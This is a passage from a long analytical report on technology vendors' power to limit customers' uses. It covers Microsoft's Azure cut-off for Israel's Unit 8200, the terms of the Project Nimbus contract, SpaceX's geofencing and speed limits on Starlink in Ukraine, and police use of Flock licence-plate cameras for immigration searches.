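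The case is best read as a breach of Microsoft's terms, although the public evidence that the calls belonged to civilians still comes from the reporters' sources. It is less certain that the unit's use of Azure drifted from its original purpose. If the sources are right, Sariel wanted Azure for bulk storage of intercepted calls from the beginning, and the plan conflicted with Microsoft's terms from the day the unit signed up. Microsoft says it was dealing with the unit over cybersecurity, in which case the unit went from testing the cloud's defences to storing recordings there in bulk. Under either account, the storage could have grown later. One intelligence officer told the reporters that enthusiasm for storing calls from Gaza rose during the war, once the army expected to control the territory for a long time.

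### How customer privacy hides misuse

A bank or hospital will not put its files on another company's computers unless it trusts that company not to read them. Microsoft promises its customers that it won't, and Smith told staff that the promise has business value for this reason. The promise makes no exception for customers suspected of breaking the terms, so Microsoft's own rules barred it from looking at the recordings that would show whether a customer was violating its ban on mass surveillance of civilians.

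Smith thanked The Guardian and wrote that some of its sources, who were outside the company, knew things that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy promises to customers. The reporters' sources in Israeli intelligence fit that description because they could say what the unit was storing. Narayanan and Kapoor hoped that vendors would catch misuse by monitoring an account's requests, but that does not help here because Microsoft had agreed not to read them.

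Microsoft's staff also kept raising the issue while the company was saying it had found nothing. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, campaigned against the Israeli contracts. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference, and in August protesters occupied Smith's office. By late September, more than a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests, according to SecurityWeek.

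Privacy cannot explain everything that Microsoft missed, because its second review found evidence without opening a file. The company knew that its customer was a signals-intelligence unit. If The Guardian's account of the documents is correct, Microsoft also knew that the unit planned to move most of its data to Azure. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Microsoft denies that it knew, and a single unnamed source is weak evidence against the denial.

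A vendor could run the same kind of check routinely. It could monitor how much data an account stores, where the data is held, and which AI services the account uses, and ask for an explanation when an intelligence unit combines thousands of terabytes of storage with large-scale transcription of speech. The vendor would still have to rely on the customer's answer, because billing records don't show whether the transcribed calls were made by militants or civilians.

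### The inquiry at Microsoft Israel

Microsoft's headquarters may have known less than its Israeli branch about how Israel's defence ministry used the company's systems. In the spring of 2026, headquarters sent a team to Israel to examine the branch's work with the ministry. In early May, Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the branch's head for four years, would leave at the end of the month. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (Globes, 2026) linked his departure to the inquiry and reported that it had also covered military units other than Unit 8200. Several managers in the branch's governance department left too. According to Globes, the complaint was that local management had not been fully open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems.

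Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* gives a similar account of the inquiry and the departures. Globes reported that Microsoft France would run the Israeli branch for the time being, but company sources told Ynet that this was untrue. Both outlets relied largely on unnamed sources. ArcaMax points out that neither Microsoft nor Haimovich has tied his departure to the inquiry. The company said only that he would "embark on a new professional path". In August Microsoft replaced him with Nati Amsterdam, who had led Nvidia's Israeli business, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026).

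If local managers held information back, that would help explain the findings of the first review, which relied on what employees chose to disclose. +972 Magazine reports that some of the Microsoft staff who worked with Unit 8200 had once served in it. According to Ynet, Microsoft's engineers also had instructions not to name the unit. Such employees might well not have volunteered what they knew.

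### The five measures of June 2026

Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with its final summary. It lists five changes, some of which follow suggestions from Covington:

1. Microsoft will strengthen the human rights checks that it makes before signing contracts for national security work.
2. It will review how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
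3. It will periodically re-examine its acceptable use and national security policies, and how it applies them, when the scope of a project changes or events intervene.
4. It will give employees more guidance on what the policies mean in practice and on when to refer a question upwards.
5. It will offer employees more ways to raise concerns. One of these, a form called Trusted Technology Review that accepts anonymous reports, had already opened in the autumn of 2025.

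The third measure addresses use drift most directly, because a check before signing cannot catch a use that begins or grows two years later. Microsoft does not explain why security clearances needed a review. A likely reason is that an employee with an Israeli clearance may learn what a military unit is doing but be forbidden by secrecy rules to tell managers in the United States. If so, Microsoft's anonymous form will not solve the problem, because an employee who used it might break the law.

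All five measures concern people and procedures. The summary describes no new technical check on what customers store or run, and Microsoft still promises not to read their content. The pre-contract checks might have helped in 2021, when senior executives met the unit's commander and could have asked what data he wanted to store. Once a contract is under way, Microsoft will still depend on employees noticing problems and being willing to report them.

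### Critics' demands and Microsoft's answer

Human rights groups welcomed the cut-off but asked Microsoft to go further. In a letter of 26 September 2025, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and others urged the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities, suspend any service that contributes to abuses, and end the business relationship in such cases, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). Amnesty International separately asked Microsoft to investigate all its sales and transfers of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid whom Microsoft had fired in 2024, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that it covered only a few services for one unit.

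Investors also pressed Microsoft, with less success. In July 2025 a group of 60 investors with $80 million of its shares asked it to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. That December, shareholders rejected a proposal that the company assess how well its human rights checks work, The National reported.

Microsoft has responded by improving its procedures and keeping the customer. The June 2026 summary announces no suspensions beyond those of September 2025, and it covers Covington's factual findings in a few sentences. Critics regard this brevity as a broken promise, because Microsoft had said in August 2025 that it would share the findings with the public. On 7 December 2026, the day before the company's annual meeting, a coalition of legal and human rights groups demanded a full report of the findings. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products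 and Services* (2026), the coalition also wants an independent investigation of every Israeli government contract that may contribute to violations of international law, and wants Microsoft to end any service that may do so.

Others worry about the power Microsoft used. In May 2025, when the company was still defending its customer, Emelia Probasco, who studied the Maven Smart System, had already compared Microsoft's terms to "a tank manufacturer telling a country you can only use our tanks" for certain purposes. Berger sees a case for such power, because courts and security agencies seldom restrain surveillance in wartime and an outside company may be the only check left, but he asks where it should stop. A vendor that objects to the surveillance itself, and not just to hosting it, might also have to object when the same unit uses Word or Windows. He adds that security agencies may respond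 to cut-offs by avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

Israel's defence ministry seems to be turning to other suppliers. Its contract with Microsoft is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reports that both sides want to continue on a smaller scale. Globes estimates that the military's computing units have already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, which hold the government's main cloud contract, Project Nimbus. The terms of that contract reportedly make it harder for the two companies to cancel.

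## Project Nimbus: a contract that limits the vendor's power to stop

Microsoft could switch off services to Unit 8200 because the Israeli military had bought them on Microsoft's terms. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that option in 2021, when they won Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract. Whether a use that the vendor's policy forbids breaches such a contract depends on which document takes precedence when the two conflict.

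### Who buys through Nimbus

In April 2021 Israel's finance ministry chose Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM to build data centres in Israel and sell cloud services from them. The contract was worth 4 billion shekels, about $1.2 billion, and KQED reports that it runs for seven years. Solomon writes in *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services* that the project would help "government ministries and other public entities" move their servers to the cloud.

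The Israeli government did not hide the military's part in Project Nimbus, however. Biometric Update quotes the finance ministry as promising a cloud for "the government, the defense establishment and others". *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners of Israel's $1.2 billion milestone cloud* (Orbach, 2021) also named the military as a customer when the ministry announced the award.

The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reports that a 63-page tender document requires two state-owned arms makers to buy cloud services through Nimbus. Extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre show that the other required customers include the Bank of Israel, the airports authority and the Settlement Division, which works to expand Israeli settlements in the West Bank.

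### Google's description of the contract

Google has described Nimbus more narrowly than its customer has. It usually says that the contract covers work by "Israeli government ministries" on its commercial cloud and is "not directed at" secret or highly sensitive work, or at military work connected with weapons or intelligence.

Google sells to Israel's defence ministry. TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* reported that the ministry has its own "landing zone", a secure entry point to Google Cloud, citing a draft contract from March 2024. In the draft, the ministry sought Google's help in giving several units access to automation tools. The New Arab reported that Google billed more than $1 million for the advice, after a 15 per cent discount under the "Nimbus framework". According to Responsible Statecraft, security sources told +972 Magazine and Local Call that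 the army bought far more cloud services during the war, and that most of its purchases from Google and Amazon went through Nimbus.

None of this strictly disproves Google's statement. "Not directed at" describes an aim without forbidding any use, and a defence ministry also has non-military work, such as payroll. The statement may also be accurate about classified work. According to internal reports described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), Nimbus would carry unclassified work for the defence ministry and for Shin Bet, the domestic security service, while classified work would go to a second contract, code-named Natrolite. Google did not answer when asked whether it was involved in Natrolite.

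### What Google knew before it signed

Google's lawyers and managers expected to have little control. In December 2020 a company lawyer, Edward du Boulay, told executives that if Google won, it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He warned that the government could change the contract on its own and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages over breaches of permitted uses.

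An internal risk report in January 2021 forecast revenue of $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 from a cloud region for Israel, including sales to private companies. It also acknowledged that Google's services could be linked to human rights violations in the West Bank, and that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how its customer used them. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, advised it to withhold machine learning and AI tools from the military. Google later made its full range of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

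Google told Wired and *TIME* in 2024 that the ministries had agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and it linked to the public copies of both. Those terms forbid uses that can cause "death, serious harm, or injury". But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an overview of the contract from the Israeli government's procurement site. According to the overview, the government adjusted each supplier's service agreement, no other terms of service govern what it buys, and it "may make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue.

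The finance ministry calls the adjusted terms confidential, so nobody outside the deal can tell how much they differ from Google's standard ones. A Google spokesperson declined to discuss them and said the company had been "very clear" about the terms that govern Nimbus.

### The reported ban on suspending service

When reporters asked in 2021 whether the companies could shut down services, Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the finance ministry, replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." According to Data Center Dynamics, Ganz also said the companies could not deny services to particular government bodies. A vendor under that rule could not do what Microsoft did, which was to cut off a single military unit while keeping the rest of the government as a customer.

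In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published more detail from leaked documents, including a final version of the contract. *‘No Restrictions’ and a Secret ‘Wink’* (Abraham, 2025) reported that the companies had agreed not to suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use broke their terms of service. Officials wanted this protection because they feared that foreign courts, employees or shareholders might press the companies to withdraw.

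A government can reasonably want such a term. If it moves its tax records and benefit payments onto a foreign company's servers, it needs to know that the company won't switch them off during a political dispute. The Nimbus term is unusual because it reportedly gives the army and intelligence services the same protection as the tax office.

### The coded payments

The investigation also described a way for the companies to warn Israel when a foreign authority obtains its data. A court can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's files and forbid it to tell the customer. Under the Nimbus contract, the company would reportedly then send the Israeli government a sum of money that identifies the country that issued the order.

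The Wire explains that the amount is the country's telephone dialling code followed by enough zeros to make four digits. An order from the United States, whose code is +1, would produce a payment of 1,000 shekels, and one from Britain, whose code is +44, would produce 4,400. Dawn's *Israel demanded Google, Amazon use secret code to bypass legal obligations* (2025) reports that the company must pay within 24 hours. The contract calls these payments "special compensation", and the reporters found that officials called the method a "wink".

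Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. Amazon pointed to its "rigorous global process" for handling lawful orders, Inside Telecom reported. The leaked terms are evidence that the companies agreed to make such payments, but not that either has made one. According to an internal Google report written after the company won the bid, it would have to consult Israel before answering foreign law enforcement requests, and sometimes get approval, which "could cause us to breach international legal orders / law".

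The payments would make it harder for a foreign investigator to secretly examine how Israel uses the cloud, which matters because the vendor has so little ability to examine that use itself. The payments do not change what Israel may do with the cloud.

### How the order of documents decides whether there is a breach

A large cloud deal consists of a main contract, tender conditions, the vendor's terms of service and its acceptable use policy. Different people write these documents, so they sometimes conflict. Contracts often include an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks the documents so that the higher one prevails in a conflict.

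Suppose a vendor's policy bans surveillance that violates people's rights, and a military customer uses the vendor's cloud for exactly that. Four questions determine whether the customer has broken the contract:

1. Is the policy part of the contract? If the parties replaced it with something else, the ban does not bind this customer. The Nimbus overview suggests that they replaced at least Google's standard terms of service. Google maintains that its acceptable use policy still applies, and The Intercept also writes that the government agreed to follow it.
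2. Does the policy cover this use? Google's policy bans violating "the legal rights of others", which might include unlawful surveillance. The internal report that Google wrote after winning the bid, however, treated the policy as a rule against material such as sexual imagery and computer viruses. Before the government agreed to the policy, Google saw a "relatively low risk" that it would break it.
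3. Does another document permit the use? The Nimbus overview allows "any use of any service", with no exception for surveillance.
4. Which document prevails? If the policy ranks higher, the surveillance is a breach. If the main contract ranks higher, the permission defeats the ban and there is no breach. A vendor that cut the customer off could then be the one breaking the contract.

How the Nimbus contract ranks its documents is not public, but Google's later internal report describes a rule that would have much the same effect. Where Google's terms conflict with the government's requirements, the reading "most advantageous to the customer" prevails. A customer accused of a forbidden use would therefore win at the fourth step, however the documents were ranked.

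The ban on suspension matters only if the customer is found in breach. Google could not then stop the service, and du Boulay had warned that it could hardly sue for damages either. The two reported terms thus protect the customer against both a finding of breach and its consequences.

Google's executives may have had this ranking in mind when they said that the documents did not conflict. In July 2021 Boaz Maoz, who ran Google Cloud in Israel, told Orbach that there was "no contradiction" between the terms of service and the contract, and that Google would fulfil the contract "in its entirety" (*Only the State of Israel will decide what is done*, 2021). Both statements can be true if the contract overrides the terms wherever they differ.

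The internal documents keep one limit on customers, who may use the services for any reason except to violate the law that applies to them. For an Israeli ministry, that presumably means mainly Israeli law, and the contract is under Israel's exclusive jurisdiction. Israel therefore writes most of the rules that limit its own conduct. American contracts that let the government override a vendor's terms for any lawful purpose raise the same problem.

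Nimbus may also override the limits of companies that never bid for it. Government bodies can get other firms' software through its digital marketplace, and a document quoted by The Intercept rules out restrictions there "of any kind, including 'permitted use' rules". A small software firm that lists its product could therefore lose its ban on military use. Israeli arms makers have also obtained other companies' AI models from Amazon. Quds News Network, a pro-Palestinian outlet summarising another Intercept report, says the arms maker Rafael got access to Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Anthropic bans weapons development, but the outlet does not say what Rafael used Claude for or whether the marketplace rule applied.

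### The photographs on Amazon's servers

The most specific account of a military use is a Guardian report of 16 November 2026, based on leaked documents and military sources. The Guardian reported that an Israeli military department called Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The department wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, which can match faces. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* explains that soldiers had photographed displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza, and that the military then compared the pictures with its databases to identify people and flag suspected militants. The military also reportedly used Rekognition to look for hostages.

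AWS replied that it has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. But the department had reportedly told Amazon about the upload and its purpose, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. If so, Amazon knew what the customer was doing even if it could not see the photographs. The Israeli military declined to comment.

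The consequences for the people in the photographs are less clear. The documents do not establish how accurate a match had to be, whether a person checked it, or whether Rekognition decided any particular arrest, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*.

### Was Nimbus ever narrow?

The evidence for a narrow first limit is weak, because it consists only of Google's public statements about what the contract was aimed at. Amazon has said little about Nimbus, so there is hardly a first limit to compare with the photographs in its case. The evidence against a narrow limit is that the finance ministry referred to the defence establishment in 2021 and the overview permits "any use". On this evidence, Nimbus was never narrow and military use of it is not drift, even if it surprised people who had relied on Google's description.

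This conclusion is based on a published summary, leaked documents and Google's own predictions, because the full contract and the adjusted terms remain secret. If the adjusted terms kept Google's ban on uses that cause injury, and gave it priority over the permission for any use, some military uses could still be breaches. Neither company is known to have tried to suspend a service, so no court has had to decide what the ban on suspension means.

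The digital-rights group EFF raised its concerns with Google and Amazon in 2024 and wrote to them again in 2025. At that point, EFF said, Google had given no substantive reply and Amazon had not acknowledged the request. In 2026, EFF complained that Google had still not resolved the contradictions between its statements and the contract's reported terms. *Google and Amazon* argues that companies with this much warning should not wait for "definitive proof" of abuse before they act.

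Israelnetz's *Google und Israel* (2026) reported in June that students had walked out of a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In July activists protested against Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, at a summit in Geneva, according to OECD's *Protesters Target Amazon Over AI Support for Israeli Military Operations* (2026). After the report on the photographs, a group called Amazon Worker Intifada started petitions demanding that Amazon stop selling facial recognition to Israel, according to Saunders's *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate* (2026).

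If the leaked terms are accurate, a company that agreed with the protesters would still have to break its contract to withdraw. According to Google's internal report, Israel could extend the deal to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". Even so, in November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned about the risks of depending on foreign AI companies.

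## Starlink in Ukraine: a vendor restricts weapon use by technical means

Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the power to suspend Israel's cloud service, but SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, kept a similar power in Ukraine and used it. Although its product there, Starlink, is a satellite internet service and not an AI system, the case is a good test of technical gating. SpaceX tried to keep a general-purpose product out of weapons during a war without relying on the customer to obey a contract.

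A Starlink terminal is an antenna about the size of a pizza box that connects to thousands of satellites in low orbit. SpaceX runs the satellites, so a terminal works only where and when the company lets it.

### From hospitals to attack drones

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink stations. Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active. Starlink helped keep the government running in the first months, because Ukraine had moved state data to the cloud and needed a connection to reach it. By April 2025 the country had received more than 50,000 terminals, according to Reuters (2025). Poland had bought about half of them and was paying the subscriptions.

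The army adopted Starlink just as quickly. Troops used it to talk to their commanders, drone operators used it to stream video and find targets, and artillery units used it to aim. Ukrainians later fitted Starlink antennas to sea drones and bomber drones so that a distant operator could steer them and see what they were about to hit.

At a conference in February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, objected to Ukraine's offensive use of Starlink, saying, "Our intent was never to have them use it for offensive purposes." According to news agency reports quoted by the blog Mesazona (2023), she added that using Starlink with drones went beyond SpaceX's agreement with Ukraine, which was meant for humanitarian purposes such as connecting hospitals, banks and families. But Fox Business' *SpaceX limits Ukraine's military use of Starlink satellite business* reported that she considered typical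 military communications permitted. Such communications are hard to separate from offensive use in a war, since an officer can order a strike in an ordinary call. The agreement is not public, so the evidence for this first limit is mainly Shotwell's description of it.

### What the standard terms say

Starlink's terms of service for American customers state that the product is not "designed or intended" for offensive or defensive weapons. The sentence describes the product without expressly forbidding any use. It appears in a clause about export controls, which warns that modifying a terminal for military use may mean it needs US government authorisation.

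Other terms are firmer. Customers may not mount a terminal on any aircraft without written consent, and may use the service only at locations SpaceX authorised. SpaceX can suspend an account immediately and without notice if the customer breaks the terms or a government agency requests it.

In October 2026 Musk described the rule differently, saying that the commercial service was for "civilian or defensive use", according to *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026). The published sentence treats offensive and defensive weapons alike, so a drone that shoots down incoming attack drones would fall outside the product's intended use, even though Musk's version would allow it.

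### Coverage by area

SpaceX divides its coverage map into hexagonal cells and can switch off service in some of them, which is called geofencing. A volunteer who had built internet infrastructure in the United States told Euromaidan Press, in *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, that "they know exactly where those Starlink terminals are located". But SpaceX cannot tell from a terminal's location what its owner is doing with it. Switching off a cell stops a drone attack guided through it, but also disconnects any field hospital or household there.

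The best-documented shutdown took place around 30 September 2022, while Ukrainian forces were advancing in the Kherson region. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage there and in other areas that Russia had seized. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for a failed encirclement at Beryslav, which Ukraine later retook. One witness remembered the outage lasting several hours and another remembered several days.

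SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Musk had written in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing."

A better-known story about Crimea is a weaker example. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered coverage there cut in September 2022 to stop an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. If Musk's version is right, he left an existing limit in place near Crimea, whereas at Kherson he cut off service that troops were already using.

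Nobody has tied the Kherson order to a breach of Starlink's terms. The three people believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear that some senior US officials shared. A company that can cut off service to enforce a use limit can also cut it off based on a judgement it has never written down.

### The 2023 statement and the Pentagon contract

Shotwell said in February 2023 that SpaceX had taken steps against the use of Starlink on attack drones: "There are things that we can do, and have done." She did not describe the steps. Soon after, Fedorov acknowledged that SpaceX could geofence its service, but said that all the terminals in Ukraine worked properly. By July 2025 some Ukrainian attack drones carried Starlink antennas, so SpaceX's steps had not permanently ended this use.

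In October 2022 Musk complained about the cost of supporting Ukraine, which he expected to reach $100 million by the end of the year. In mid-2023 the US Department of Defense agreed to pay for Starlink there. It has not published the terms, but Quilty Space, a research firm, values an ongoing agreement at $537 million.

Ukraine's forces also came to use Starshield, a version of Starlink that SpaceX developed for government and national-security customers. It relies on the same satellites, and the U.S. Department of Defense is its biggest customer. *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, calls Starshield the backbone of Ukraine's drone operations.

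If Shotwell described the original agreement correctly, the early drone flights breached it. The later flights using Starshield look more like the result of a renegotiation, in which the US government paid for a service that suited the use SpaceX had objected to. Neither classification is certain without access to the contracts.

### Speed limits

Russian troops also obtained Starlink terminals, although SpaceX has never officially sold them in Russia. Reports of terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men date back to 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). At first Russian soldiers used the terminals for internet access and to relay drone video, but at the end of 2025 they began attaching them to drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the front. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) describes a Russian unit that attacked moving vehicles on the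 main Ukrainian supply road in the western Donbas.

After Ukraine asked SpaceX for help, terminals in the country began to lose their connection above a certain speed around the end of January 2026. SpaceX knows where each terminal is and can presumably calculate its speed from that. The Record, citing a Ukrainian military outlet, reported a preliminary limit of about 75 kilometres an hour. Russian strike drones typically fly faster than that, so the limit would stop their operators from steering them in real time.

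The speed limit also affected people travelling by road in Ukraine. On 30 January they lost their internet connections, some at 75 to 100 kilometres an hour and others at 140 to 160, according to the company blog Adaptis. Fedorov, by then defence minister, apologised the next day. Ukraine's own military drones would also have failed if SpaceX had applied the limit to everyone, but Meduza reports that Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield's protocols. Speed alone cannot distinguish a Russian drone from a Ukrainian one, so the exemption depended on which service a terminal used.

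### The list of approved terminals

At the start of February 2026 the Ukrainian cabinet approved a whitelist of verified terminals, the only ones that would connect. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) reported the decision on 2 February. The defence ministry ran the scheme with SpaceX. Owners had to submit the numbers of their terminal and of their account, if they had one. Military communications officers entered their units' terminals in an army system, while civilians had to bring identity papers to a service centre. Even approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly, according to *Countering russian drones* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

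On 5 February Fedorov announced that listed terminals were working and Russian ones were already blocked. Ukrainians who had not registered in time lost service too. The ministry's *How to complete Starlink verification* warned of waits of up to 48 hours and acknowledged that people were queuing from early morning at centres that were short of electricity. Owners could not check whether a terminal was on the list. When asked how to appeal against a block, the ministry said this was a security matter.

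The restriction seems to have disrupted Russian forces, though the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, called it a catastrophe for Russian command and said that assaults had halted, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. A source in Ukraine's General Staff described a smaller effect, with fewer attacks in some areas (bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026)).

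The list worked better than a map or a speed limit could because the Ukrainian state knew which terminals belonged to its own people. SpaceX could not easily have sorted them alone, since near the front both armies used the same equipment and some Russian terminals had foreign accounts. But a list identifies only devices and accounts, so a registered terminal has the same entry whether it carries a family's video call or a drone's targeting video.

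### The slowdown of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 Ukraine's military command reported that drones using Starshield were losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again. Because a speed cap applies to offensive and defensive flights alike, the limits disrupted strikes on Russian forces and also slowed the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russia's Shahed attack drones.

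It is still unclear who ordered the slowdown. Two US officials and a Western official blamed someone inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior US official responded that "No such request was ever made by the president", which doesn't rule out a request from someone else. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limit was a matter for the military or the president.

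On 24 October, as Ukraine announced that normal speeds had returned, Musk separately accused Ukraine's military of breaking the commercial Starlink service's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes. He added, "That loophole was closed last week." Beskrestnov replied that commercial terminals on drones already stopped working above 70 to 90 kilometres an hour in Ukraine and did not work at all in Russia, so his side "physically" could not use them for medium-range or deep strikes. His argument does not rule out slower drones at short range, so both men could be partly right. Neither statement explains why Starshield slowed down.

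Nine senators from both parties asked the Department of Defense's inspector general to investigate. He declined, calling the disruption a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force, which oversee the SpaceX contract (ABC News, *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine*, 2026). In November, Ukraine said the limits were back (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*, 2026). A leading Democrat in Congress then threatened to withhold money for SpaceX's systems until lawmakers learned who was responsible (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk's SpaceX without answers*, 2026).

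The dispute continued into December. By then Kyiv was saying SpaceX had cited a technical issue, while Musk maintained he had restricted only Starlink (Vivdych 2026, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*). President Volodymyr Zelensky said a cap over occupied land was keeping interceptors from catching jet-powered Shaheds.

### What the controls achieved

Gating worked best against people who were never supposed to have the service. Once Ukraine had a list of registered terminals, SpaceX shut out unregistered Russian ones within days, although this came about two years after the first reports of Russian use. SpaceX was much less successful at limiting what its own customer did. Shotwell's measures of early 2023 did not keep Starlink off Ukrainian attack drones, and within months of her speech the US government was paying for the service.

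The limits on speed and place were also negotiable. Ukraine's military obtained an exemption from the speed limits of early 2026 through Starshield, then lost part of it in October. Zelensky said his defence ministry had also sought US approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink on Russian territory (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*). Beskrestnov's remark in October suggests that the commercial service, at least, still stopped at the border.

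Users looked for substitutes when negotiation failed. Seven weeks after the October slowdown began, Tucker and Lawrence (2026) reported in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that militaries were scrambling for alternatives. A vendor that runs its own service can cut a customer off quickly. OpenAI later chose this arrangement by supplying the Department of Defense only from the cloud. How long a cut-off matters depends on how soon the customer can find another supplier.

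### Who should hold the switch

Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, complained in a 2025 debate that Musk alone controls Starlink, so access to a vital service depends on "his whims". Kherson is the best evidence for this objection, which US officials later raised against AI companies. If Reuters' sources are right, Musk changed the course of a battle there without warning the troops involved. Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon for an explanation learned little.

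The usual defense of SpaceX's restrictions is that a vendor may decide what it sells. SpaceX offered Ukraine communications, supplied the first terminals itself and, by Shotwell's account, never agreed to provide part of a weapon. It also has to protect its satellites from attack. Stanford Law School's *How Silicon Valley's Satellites Can Be Targeted* (2025) argues that their use by Ukraine's military makes them lawful targets, and Russia warned the United Nations in September 2022 that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation".

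This is a good defence of limits that the customer knows about in advance, such as a ban on mounting terminals on drones or a refusal to extend coverage to Crimea, but not of the Kherson shutdown, which also cut the ordinary military communications that Shotwell later called permitted.

An army that depends on a satellite service can still be cut off if a government, rather than the company, controls it. If Musk's account of Starshield is correct, Ukraine was relying in October 2026 on a service that another state controlled, under a contract to which Ukraine may not have been a party. Other governments have considered the same risk. A person familiar with the Italian president's views told Reuters that Italy needed "assurances that we can't be shut down". Israel reportedly obtained a similar term for Nimbus. Taiwan is developing its own satellite network. Poland, which pays for much of Ukraine's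 Starlink service, uses several satellite systems for its own needs and accepts the extra cost.

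## Flock licence-plate cameras: from local crime to immigration enforcement

Flock Safety, an American company that sells licence-plate cameras to towns and police forces, requires officers to type a reason for every search. SpaceX had no similar record for its terminals in Ukraine, and knew where they were but not what their owners were doing with them. Many officers gave Flock their real reasons, and the public learned from these entries that cameras sold to solve local crime were also being used to help federal agents find immigrants.

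### How a town's cameras join a national network

Flock cameras are solar-powered, are mounted on poles and photograph every passing car. Software identifies the plate number, make and colour, along with details such as a roof rack or a broken window. Flock stores all this in a central database. An officer can search it by plate or description to see where and when cameras recorded a car, or ask for an alert the next time it passes one. In August 2026, Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), put the number of cameras at more than 120,000.

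Each customer's cameras and records form a separate network, which the customer can keep private, share with agencies it names, or open to police across the state or the country. Ticking a single box in the settings turns on the national option, according to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR). The ACLU says about 75 per cent of Flock's police customers share nationally. National sharing lets a small town with a dozen cameras search tens of thousands, and lets police it has never heard of search the town's cameras.

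### Searches for immigration agents

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported on a search log from the police in Danville, Illinois, that researchers had obtained through a public records request. Officers across the country had searched Danville's cameras and typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE WARRANT". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, had no contract with Flock, so it asked local police to search on its behalf, sometimes as an informal favour.

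The reporters counted more than 4,000 such searches, including some that assisted other federal investigations and some with only a possible immigration focus. Some of the searches that mentioned ICE were made during the Biden administration, but every search that gave "immigration" as its reason came after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

Whether these searches broke a rule depends on where the officer and the camera were. Some states let their police help ICE freely. Washington state forbids its police to spend local resources on civil immigration enforcement, and a 2023 Illinois law bars operators of plate readers from sharing data for that purpose. An officer in a state that allows such help could still search cameras in a state that restricts it.

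### The Texas search

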